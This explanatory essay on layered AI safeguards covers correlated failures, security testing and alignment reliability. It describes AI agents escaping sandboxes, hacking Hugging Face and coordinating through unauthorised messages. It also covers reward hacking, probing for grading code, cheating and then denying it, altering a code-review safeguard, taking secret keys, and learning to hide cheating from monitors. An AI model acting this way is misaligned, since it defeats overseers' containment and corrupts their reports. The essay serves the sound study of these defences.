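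Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, though it fitted the data even worse than that figure suggests.

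Some of the shared errors were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also indicates a straight line. Roughly half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. All the common faults appeared at both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap.

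Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that students had written the programs by a casual process, with too little testing, for a problem too small to allow much variety, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed out that their programs failed only 0.07% of the time on average, less than any failure rate published for a UCLA experiment. The critics had counted identical faults instead of failures on the same input, and hadn't tested for independence. Two programs with quite different faults can still fail together if both faults affect the same difficult case.

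The strongest part of the reply concerns a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics took part, but it reached the same conclusion about independence. The experiment's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, gives a reason to expect this result. Redundant hardware works well against physical wear because parts wear out independently, but software faults are design faults.

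Knight and Leveson found that redundancy still helped. When they combined their programs in groups of three, the majority failed about 40 times in a million, against an average of 700 in a million for a single program. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but if the failures had been independent, the majority would have failed only about once in a million. Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others.

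Littlewood explains why separately written programs fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails one time in 100 overall, but two programs fail together one time in 1,000. That is ten times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates, even though neither program influenced the other.

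The same reasoning gives some hope, because if developers deliberately make two systems work in different ways, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood shows that, in theory, such a pair could fail together less often than two independent systems would. But it is difficult to show that this has happened. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that several layers fail together less than one time in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a joint failure, and a tester who can run that many doesn't need to assume independence.

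Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making code cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. If a single model writes them all, they probably won't differ more than the 27 students' programs did.

### Common causes in AI safeguards

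According to Rausand, looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. AI laboratories have many such similarities.

Shared infrastructure is the most obvious reason layers of defence fail together. OpenAI's package service gave agents in many separate sandboxes the same possible way out. Counting those sandboxes as separate barriers would have been like counting Fukushima's backup generators as independent safeguards when one tsunami could disable them together. Monitoring can have the same weakness if its records are stored on machines that an agent with administrator rights could alter.

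A shared contractor can spread a mistake in much the same way. One misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular led to all six of Anthropic's break-ins. If several laboratories buy the same exercises from one firm, they may all end up with the same setup error. Each may also be reassured by the others' clean records, although those records would all depend on the same unchecked assumption.

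Monitors are a harder case because developers often use one language model to watch another, and if both come from the same family, they share much of their training. A misleading argument that convinces the agent may also convince the monitor. Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation misled one set of Anthropic's monitors in this way, and the AI agents that read the Hugging Face transcripts also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. Neither case proves that a shared model family was the cause, since an unrelated model might have believed the same text. A monitor from another company is probably better, but it isn't independent, because models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, just as the programmers in Virginia and California had learned much the same geometry.

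A decision can also remove several layers at once, as when OpenAI ran the July tests without several of its usual safeguards. Most of OpenAI's safeguards did not apply to the runs in which the agents were most likely to attack something, so a list of them would have overstated how well those runs were protected.

Of the causes that could make several layers fail together, pessimists worry most about a gain in capability. A more capable model may be better at finding flaws in a sandbox, recognising a test and giving a monitor plausible reasons for what it is doing. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model is harder to monitor.

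Nobody knows in advance how large the next gain in capability will be, and that uncertainty alone makes the layers' failures correlated. In an invented example, a developer has three layers of defence. There is a 90% chance that the next model will be an ordinary one, against which each layer fails 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that it will be so capable that each layer fails half the time. On average, each layer fails 5.9% of the time, and multiplying the three averages puts the risk of all three failing together at about one in 4,900. But in the bad case they all fail together one time in eight, so the true overall risk is about one in 80. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because all three layers face the same model, even though their failures are independent once we know which model that is.

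### When the cause is looking for a way through

A misaligned system's motives differ from other common causes of failure, such as a tsunami, because they may lead it, in effect, to search for weak points in the defences. The beta-factor model estimates how often all the layers happen to fail together. If a capable agent wants to get past them, it matters more whether any path exists on which they all fail, and how long the agent will take to find it.

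Suppose three layers of defence are each vulnerable to one approach in 100, independently of one another. A random fault gets through all three one time in a million. An agent that can retry, and that keeps its position after breaking each layer, needs only about 300 tries, or 100 per layer. The layers are still independent, but they no longer have to fail at the same time. OpenAI's agents advanced in stages like this on their way to Hugging Face.

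The million-to-one figure is misleading because it assumes a single attempt. Alarms can restore some protection by limiting how often the agent can try. If every failed try has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the run, the agent gets through all three layers about one time in eight. If the chance of an alarm is 10%, it gets through about one time in 1,300. These figures assume the agent can't tell which approaches will set off the alarm. An agent that could learn this would start with approaches that don't set it off, or disable the alarm first.

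The July attack showed that a system can behave this way without hating its developers. A system that was hiding its motives would cause a further problem. It might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so the developer would measure how well each layer stopped accidents and then rely on those measurements against a deliberate attack. If copies of the system also served as monitors, the motive that led one copy to attack could lead another not to report it.

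Alignment therefore can't be treated as just another layer of defence. If it holds, the other layers mostly have to handle accidents and outsiders, but if it fails, they also have to withstand the model's attempts to defeat them, so they fail more often.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers might respond by using several alignment techniques, so that a model's motives don't depend on any one of them. Dung and Mai considered seven such techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, to see whether the techniques would fail under the same ones.

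Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. A variant replaces the people with an AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

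In Dung and Mai's analysis, these three share almost all their weaknesses. All could fail if capability jumps suddenly or rises too far, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if it behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations. All rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. None reliably prevents emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Unlike the other two, human feedback doesn't give AI systems an opportunity to collude.

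Other techniques have different weaknesses, but they tend to cost more or remain unproven. A "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the combined work. Dung and Mai find relatively few shared weaknesses in these, but expect companies to resist the cost or the loss of performance. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which are both cheaper. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion is not a problem for it, but a model that became deceptive early on might be able to evade it. Nobody has shown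 that the two work together in a leading model.

Dung and Mai's analysis identifies possible weaknesses but doesn't measure how often they occur. They count a technique as having a failure mode if there is a non-negligible chance that the condition defeats it, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is rough in places. For example, iterated amplification is marked in their table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The finding about the three standard techniques is more convincing than the rest, because all three make small changes to the same basic training method.

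Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often choose a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often than the alternative. The earlier arithmetic supports this. Three similar layers with a beta factor of 0.1 fail together about one time in 1,000, and adding a fourth of the same kind barely changes that. Adding a layer that fails one time in five, but independently of the others, would reduce the risk to about one in 5,000.

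Their analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls, but they consider these promising additions because controls work so differently from training. A network block, for instance, can stop a model even if it generalised badly from its training. Containment may therefore be worth more to a developer with several alignment techniques than its own failure rate suggests. But it won't be fully independent of those techniques, because a large enough gain in capability could defeat the training and the network block together.

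## How security engineers test whether layers work

Anyone can make up a failure rate for a layer of defence, but measuring one in a real system is hard. Computer security has had this difficulty for decades, because attackers choose their targets and methods, and nobody can run a million realistic break-ins to see how many succeed. Security engineers rely instead on indirect evidence, from checklists to the price buyers pay for a way to break in.

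### Checklists, penetration tests and assumed breaches

The easiest evidence to gather is a compliance checklist. An auditor confirms, for example, that a company blocks network traffic by default, records who logs in, and installs security fixes within 30 days. Checklists are good at catching safeguards that nobody put in place. An item on network connections would probably have prevented Anthropic's break-ins.

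An auditor who ticks "no direct internet access" on a checklist learns nothing about how well the block resists an attack. OpenAI's sandbox could have earned that tick in July. Some other common checklist items, such as installing fixes promptly, also protect less than they seem to. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of break-ins that the security company Mandiant investigated, estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw on average seven days before a fix exists, so a company could install every fix on the day it came out and still be too late.

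In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in. If they succeed, the company learns of at least one route it can close. Failure shows only that these specialists found no route in the time the company paid for, among the systems it let them attack. If they never get past the outermost barrier, they also leave the barriers inside it untested.

A red-team exercise imitates a real attacker more closely. The testers have a goal, such as stealing a particular file, and the defenders often don't know that the exercise is happening. In an "assumed breach" exercise, the company gives the red team a foothold at the start, such as an ordinary employee's password, and measures how far the team gets and how soon anyone notices. This tests whether an inner layer holds once an outer one has failed. But the result applies only to the kind of foothold the company chose. A barrier that stops someone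 with a stolen password may not stop someone who controls the machine the barrier runs on.

OpenAI accidentally went through something like an assumed breach. Once its agents controlled the package service, little else kept them from reaching the internet. A planned exercise that gave testers the same control would have revealed this without anyone having to find a new flaw.

Testing one layer thoroughly doesn't replace testing the full system. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Such a test can show whether a monitor notices an attack, but not whether the alert reaches somebody who understands it, which is where OpenAI's response failed on 5 July.

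### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, measures how well defenders watch their systems. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, puts the median at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

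A short dwell time does not always mean that defenders are good at detecting intruders. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment, which lowers the median. In espionage cases, where the intruders wanted to stay hidden, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving one stealthy malware program lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intrusion, they may have no record of how it began.

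The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. If a company catches five intruders within a week and never notices five others, its recorded median will be a week or less, even though it missed half the intruders.

By Mandiant's measure, some of the 2026 escapes did not take unusually long to discover. Hugging Face and AISI each needed three days or less. OpenAI was slower and took the package service offline about 40 days after its agents first reached the internet. Some of Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for up to three months, slightly less than the median for spies, even though Claude was not trying to hide. These figures probably leave out undiscovered cases. At the end of September, Green wrote that outside investigators were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites.

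The median company would also be much too slow for OpenAI's agents, which gained administrator-level access less than 13 hours after running their first command at Hugging Face. Among human criminals, the median time between one group breaking in and a second group taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat minor alerts as early signs of a serious attack, which OpenAI's staff did not do with the alert of 27 June. It also advises teams to use red-team exercises to measure how long they take to detect and respond to an attack.

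### Why alarms are easy to ignore

Mandiant's advice is hard to follow because most alarms are false. A monitor might check 100,000 runs, ten of which contain an escape attempt. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs, staff receive about 1,009 alerts, and only nine are real. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless runs.

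People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms find it easy to dismiss the next alarm. Anthropic admitted in August that its reviewers had sometimes written off warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Stopping work at every alert is the safe policy, but in the example it would mean about 1,000 needless stops. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing covers only the most severe alerts. That makes the rule practical, but whether work pauses then depends on how severe an alert looks at first.

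A slower, more careful check of the flagged runs helps considerably. If it rejected 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept 90% of the real ones, staff would see about ten false alarms and eight real ones. This assumes that the two checks don't share weaknesses.

### What a complete break-in costs

The rewards phone makers offer for reporting security flaws come close to putting a price on defeating several layers at once. Modern phones confine each app and protect the core of the operating system separately, so an attacker usually needs a chain of flaws, one for each barrier. Apple (2025) doubled its top reward for reporting a complete chain to $2 million, and bonuses can take it above $5 million. According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, Google now offers $1.5 million for taking over the security chip in its Pixel phones without the owner touching anything,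 provided the attacker can keep the access. Google used to offer $1 million.

| What the researcher must demonstrate | Earlier top reward | New top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: remote attack that needs no action by the user | $1 million | $2 million |
| Apple: remote attack that needs one click | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Apple: wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Apple: attack on a locked device in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
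| Apple: escape from an app's sandbox to the system's deeper protections | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Google: takeover of the Pixel security chip, with lasting access | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Google: the same takeover without lasting access | $500,000 | $750,000 |

Private brokers pay more. ForkLog reports that one of them, Crowdfense, offers up to $7 million for an exploit chain against iPhones and $5 million for one against Android phones. Brokers don't tell the manufacturer about the flaws, so their customers can keep exploiting them.

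These prices are evidence that layers make attacks more expensive. If a single common flaw gave an attacker full control of a phone, many people could sell one, and competition would lower the price. A seller who has to find several flaws and make them work together reliably will charge much more. Apple says its newer defences make such attacks drastically more expensive to develop, and that the only system-level attacks it sees used against iPhones come from spyware that cost millions of dollars to build.

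Prices measure difficulty rather badly, though. A posted reward is what a company is willing to pay, and Apple raised its rewards partly to attract more research. A broker may raise its offer because more governments want to spy on phones. If nobody claims a reward, the defence may be strong, or the people who can break it may have sold their work elsewhere.

AI that finds flaws cheaply makes an exploit's price an even less reliable measure of how strong the layers are. d'Antoine (2026) explains in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers of a secret flaw pay for exclusive use of it, and that AI shortens the time before somebody else finds it. Suppose a buyer values secret access to a phone at $100,000 a month. A chain of exploits expected to provide that access for 20 months is worth $2 million. If AI tools are likely to expose it after five months, it is worth only $500,000, even though it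 was just as hard to build and no layer has become weaker.

Prices can also stay high while some layers become weaker. Google told researchers it was prioritizing kinds of flaw that AI tools still struggle to find, and SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that it cut its Chrome payouts in the same overhaul. The rising top reward therefore mostly reflects where AI is least useful to an attacker. AISLE, which works on finding security flaws, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery isn't becoming a cheap commodity, because the market keeps repricing whatever remains scarce.

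The most striking evidence that costs are falling comes from Xint, another company that sells flaw-finding tools. Its paper *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven generally available models on one critical browser flaw that was not in their training data. The best earlier model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July a model found the flaw for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for about $4. The test covered a single flaw that the researchers already knew was there, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards a working exploit chain.

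As of August, underground prices for ready-made attacks had stayed level during the year, according to CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026), a Russian news report based on research by the security firm Bi.Zone. Bi.Zone said this was because the known AI tools couldn't yet produce a working attack without an expert. That may be true of the tools criminals can get, but OpenAI's agents had already combined previously unknown flaws into working attacks in July.

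Defenders also benefit when flaws become easier to find. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in March and 966 in September, after it began using Claude Mythos. A large number of fixes may mean that few flaws are left, or that there were always far more than anyone thought. The fixes also need checking. When researchers at 1Password tested AI-written fixes, about half left at least one way to exploit the original flaw.

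We may soon learn less from reward programmes as well. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting most reports about its open-source software because the great majority of automated ones were invalid. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) also reports that Intel has suspended its programme, although Intel hasn't confirmed why.

An even simpler problem with using market prices as a guide to AI sandboxes is that an agent doesn't buy its attack. It uses computing time that the developer gave it for another task, and it may have no reason to save that time, even if the same exploit chain would cost a spy agency millions.

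### Strong against whom

Security engineers describe a defense's strength relative to an attacker, because a lock that keeps out teenagers may not keep out professional burglars. The best-known scale in AI is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research institute RAND. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop, and roughly describes the people, time and money behind a typical attack.

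| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million |
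| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND's levels describe attacks by people trying to steal a model, but the July attack shows how they might be adapted to escapes by models. Around 1,200 agents used the main message board over about five days. If all of them had worked the whole time, that would be some 16 years of labour, compared with perhaps four for a typical level 3 attack and 100 for level 4. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how an agent's day of work compares with a specialist's. The agents also had advantages that most thieves lack, since they started inside with login details and a permitted connection to the package service.

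Developers who claim that a sandbox is secure should state which model they tested it against, how many copies ran at once and for how long, and whether the model's usual safeguards against hacking were on. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests used anything like the agents the sandbox later had to contain.

### What a mathematical proof covers

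Engineers can replace testing with proof when software is small enough. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and decides which programs may use which parts of memory. Engineers can use seL4 to divide a computer into compartments that communicate only through approved channels.

In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. Later proofs showed that, in a correctly configured system, a program in one compartment can't read or alter another's data except through approved channels. These proofs cover every instruction a program could give the kernel, including those no human has thought of, which is useful in a barrier meant to hold something cleverer than its builders. However, the original proof took about 20 person-years of work for a kernel of roughly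 10,000 lines of code, and Linux has tens of millions.

The US defence research agency DARPA ran an exercise much like an assumed breach. Engineers rebuilt software on an unmanned helicopter, using the seL4 microkernel to separate its parts. DARPA then gave a red team access to one part of the computer system and six weeks to reach the rest. The team failed to take control of the helicopter.

The seL4 proof holds only if the processor behaves as the proof assumes. In January 2018 researchers announced two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, which undermined that assumption for most modern computers. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts working on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work. Engineers had assumed that discarded work had no lasting effect, but it left traces in the processor's short-term memory, and another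 program could detect them by measuring how long certain operations took. Meltdown allowed an ordinary program to read memory reserved for the kernel, and Spectre could make a program leak its own secrets.

Neither attack required a bug in the kernel's code. The reasoning in seL4's proofs was still correct, and its developers had said that the proofs didn't cover timing leaks. But on an affected processor, data could leak from a compartment even when the kernel isolated it exactly as specified. Ordinary virtual machines and web browsers ran on the same hardware, so these separate barriers all had the same weakness. Even on a flawless processor, a proof about the kernel couldn't have corrected OpenAI's decision to connect its agents to the package service.

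### Scoring a sandbox

There is no widely accepted score for the quality of a sandbox like the severity scores that buyers of ordinary software can look up for most published flaws. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder reviewed existing security frameworks and found lists of threats, guidance for managers and a scale for how much independence to give an agent, but only one scheme that scored the parts of a sandbox. Coder sells computing environments for programmers and AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies that some sandboxes are much better than others.

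The scheme is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation of the computer, limits on resources, access to files, access to networks, handling of passwords, control over actions, and record-keeping. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the limit works only if the agent cooperates.
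- 2 means that software enforces it, though an operator could change the settings.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces it irreversibly.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox at all, as when a machine has no network device.

A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how finely each layer can be controlled. The scheme then applies fixed rules, such as counting a sandbox as dealing with data theft only if it scores at least 2 for files, networks and passwords. A company that combines several products takes the best score at each layer.

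The Coder executive tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public information, but he couldn't score several layers because OpenAI hadn't described them. He gave the network layer a 2, and passwords and control over actions a 0 or 1 each. The password score is shaky because he based it on credentials the agents stole from Hugging Face, and that theft is better evidence about Hugging Face's precautions than about OpenAI's sandbox.

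A more serious problem with the scheme is that a network score of 2 is enough to pass the network part of the data theft rule, yet the agents got out through the network. The scores describe the kind of barrier, not how often it fails or against whom. Taking the best score at each layer also ignores that two products may interfere with each other or share a weakness.

The executive names two further gaps himself. The scheme doesn't score what happens after containment fails, such as whether anything cancels passwords or shuts the agent down automatically. It scores whether a sandbox keeps good records, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. Some of OpenAI's worst failures in July were in these two areas. Most of the 26 products scored so far have been judged from their documentation, so for now the results are closer to a compliance checklist than to a penetration test. The project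 also supplies a program for checking a real sandbox, which would provide stronger evidence.

A better score would give the results of an assumed-breach test. For example, testers might turn off a named model's safeguards, give it control of one component, and find that it never reached the internet in 1,000 ten-hour runs and that staff noticed 95% of its attempts within 20 minutes. No laboratory has published such figures for the sandboxes that failed in 2026.

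### Where the analogy fails

A human penetration tester wants to find a way in because the client pays for that, but an AI system that suspects a test may change its behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios that matter most for containment, such as those where it could resist shutdown or worked with a lot of independence.

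A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem for measuring its motives than for measuring the strength of a sandbox. To test a sandbox, a developer can order the model to break out, as the researchers did with the early Mythos Preview, and it then matters much less whether the model thinks the exercise is real. But this can't show how often the model would try to escape unasked. Even the test of the sandbox gives a misleading result if the model deliberately holds back, and human testers can check for this only if they are about as good at breaking out as the model.

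The other difference is how quickly the attacker changes. Mandiant still attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to human and organisational failures, so a company that fixes the basics can expect to remain reasonably safe from most of its attackers next year. In a laboratory's sandbox, each new model is a new attacker. If Xint's experience is any guide, yearly tests would be far too infrequent, because a search that had failed in May succeeded in July for $43. A laboratory would have to repeat its assumed-breach tests with each new model before giving it other work, using a sandbox that had never held that model.

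## Whether alignment methods are reliable enough to depend on

A laboratory can test a sandbox by ordering a model to attack it, but it has no comparable way to test the model's motives. OpenAI nevertheless relies heavily on alignment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, describes alignment as the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Alignment should therefore be judged as a sandbox would be, by how often it fails, how those failures are detected, and whether it will still work on a more capable model.

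Alignment failures were common in the models of mid-2026. AISI measured how often models cheated on its cybersecurity tests by doing something prohibited or out of scope to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model sometimes tried this, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Most of this cheating was presumably much less serious than an escape, but engineers would not accept a network block that failed in one run out of eight.

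### What safe motives have to withstand

In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides the worst case into two premises: superintelligent agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do so once they can. Alignment has to make the second premise false, so that an agent doesn't take the dangerous options even when it has them. Carlsmith asks his audience to judge the premises separately. Someone who thinks the first is silly can still agree that, if it were true, everyone would be counting on the AI not to use its power.

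This standard is much harder to meet than good behaviour in a test. A developer can't give a model a real chance to seize power to see whether it declines. It has to observe the model in low-stakes situations and infer how it would act in high-stakes ones. Smaller dangers present the same problem. If a model has never found a way into another company's servers, its clean record doesn't show that it would leave them alone if it found one.

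### How training rewarded agents for getting round limits

OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It found early forms of several of them in the models' training.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This includes any forbidden steps, because the software has no information about which steps the developer would have approved of.

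Broken tasks make this worse. Suppose a task is broken so that no honest attempt can succeed, and the model probes its surroundings for another way to pass in one attempt out of 100. If half of these probes work, one attempt in 200 earns a reward, and every rewarded attempt involved probing. On a normal task that honest attempts solve 30% of the time, the same amount of probing would appear in fewer than 2% of rewarded attempts. A few broken tasks can therefore have a disproportionate effect on how much a model learns about probing. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to find them all.

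OpenAI gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could test its version only by comparing outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set the time. It explored its environment until it found that it could take full control of the machine, then changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

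OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. As the run went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools.

The agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, which made this conduct more dangerous. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

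The unauthorised communication may have come from a skill that OpenAI taught deliberately. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents using an official messaging tool, and it believes that they generalised this to situations where they had no such tool. Agents often left notes in shared systems as memory aids at first, until another agent found one and inferred that other agents were using the system. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

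Once the agents began communicating, some adopted one another's goals. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its hacking exercise into work for the swarm. Other developers may also have trouble keeping groups of agents aligned, since Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders have confirmed only part of it. Wijk and colleagues documented the cheating but did not study how it arose in training, and Redwood Research says that its investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to these behaviours after the attack, so they might have missed others. OpenAI writes only that the rewards may have contributed to the attack, and a rise in probing during training doesn't prove that they caused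 it. A better test would be to train the same model again without the broken tasks and see whether the probing still increased.

If OpenAI has identified the cause correctly, it can act on it. It is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. It also plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run, and to test the alignment of models it never intends to release. OpenAI measured the rise in probing only after the attack, an obvious failure that the thresholds would address.

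### When penalties teach concealment

Christiano calls the existing fixes "promising but partial". He worries that developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, so training may favour cheating that is harder to detect.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A model earns one point for passing a task and loses one point if the grader catches it cheating. Honest work passes one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 points. Cheating always passes unless the grader catches it. The grader catches an obvious cheat 80% of the time, for an average of −0.6 points, and a subtle cheat 20% of the time, for an average of 0.6. Training will therefore discourage the obvious cheat and encourage the subtle one. If the model switches from always using the obvious cheat to always using the subtle one, the share of runs flagged by the grader will fall from 80% to 20%, which looks like progress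 even though the model still cheats in every run.

The developer could increase the penalty. In the example, honest work scores higher on average than the subtle cheat once the penalty exceeds 3.5 points. But if the grader caught a cheat only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 89 points. If the grader also wrongly flagged one honest attempt in 100, a penalty that large would make honest work lose points on average.

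One reply to Christiano is that developers can reward a good alternative as well as punish the bad one. If the model in the example earned 0.7 points for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, stopping would score higher than the subtle cheat. OpenAI's new graders work on this principle. However, the grader has to identify which tasks are impossible, or the model will learn to give up on difficult ones. Impossible tasks are hard to identify in advance. For example, GPT-6 Astra later found legitimate solutions 1.3% of the time on a selection of the hardest ExploitGym problems.

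Punishing a model for cheating on many different tasks could also teach it a general reluctance to cheat, even where no grader would notice. Christiano says only that models sometimes learn to hide their cheating, so examples of a general reluctance wouldn't refute him. They would still matter a great deal to a developer, and OpenAI believes it has found such examples in Astra.

### Whether newer models stop at boundaries

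OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests that give both the same opportunities to overstep a limit. OpenAI wrote the tests of refusals and warnings after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access block | 64% | 19% |
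| Attacked an off-limits system while stuck on a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The hacking test is the most relevant to what happened in July. OpenAI placed a vulnerable service containing the answer next to the real target. The company says it did not train Astra on such decoys, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks. Astra's restraint is therefore some evidence that this training also discouraged cheating on the hacking test. A model that had only learned to hide its cheating from a grader would still have had to attack the planted service to get the answer, and OpenAI was watching for that.

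OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted services doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit. Coding tasks drawn from OpenAI staff's own work support the warning. In one, Astra had to deploy an urgent change, so it altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code. In another, while investigating duplicate notifications, it took a service's secret key without asking and used it to read messages. Astra received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks and was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

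The halving of serious flags may overstate how much Astra's behaviour improved. OpenAI's monitor looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. This objection doesn't apply to the planted service, where the attack itself was the evidence.

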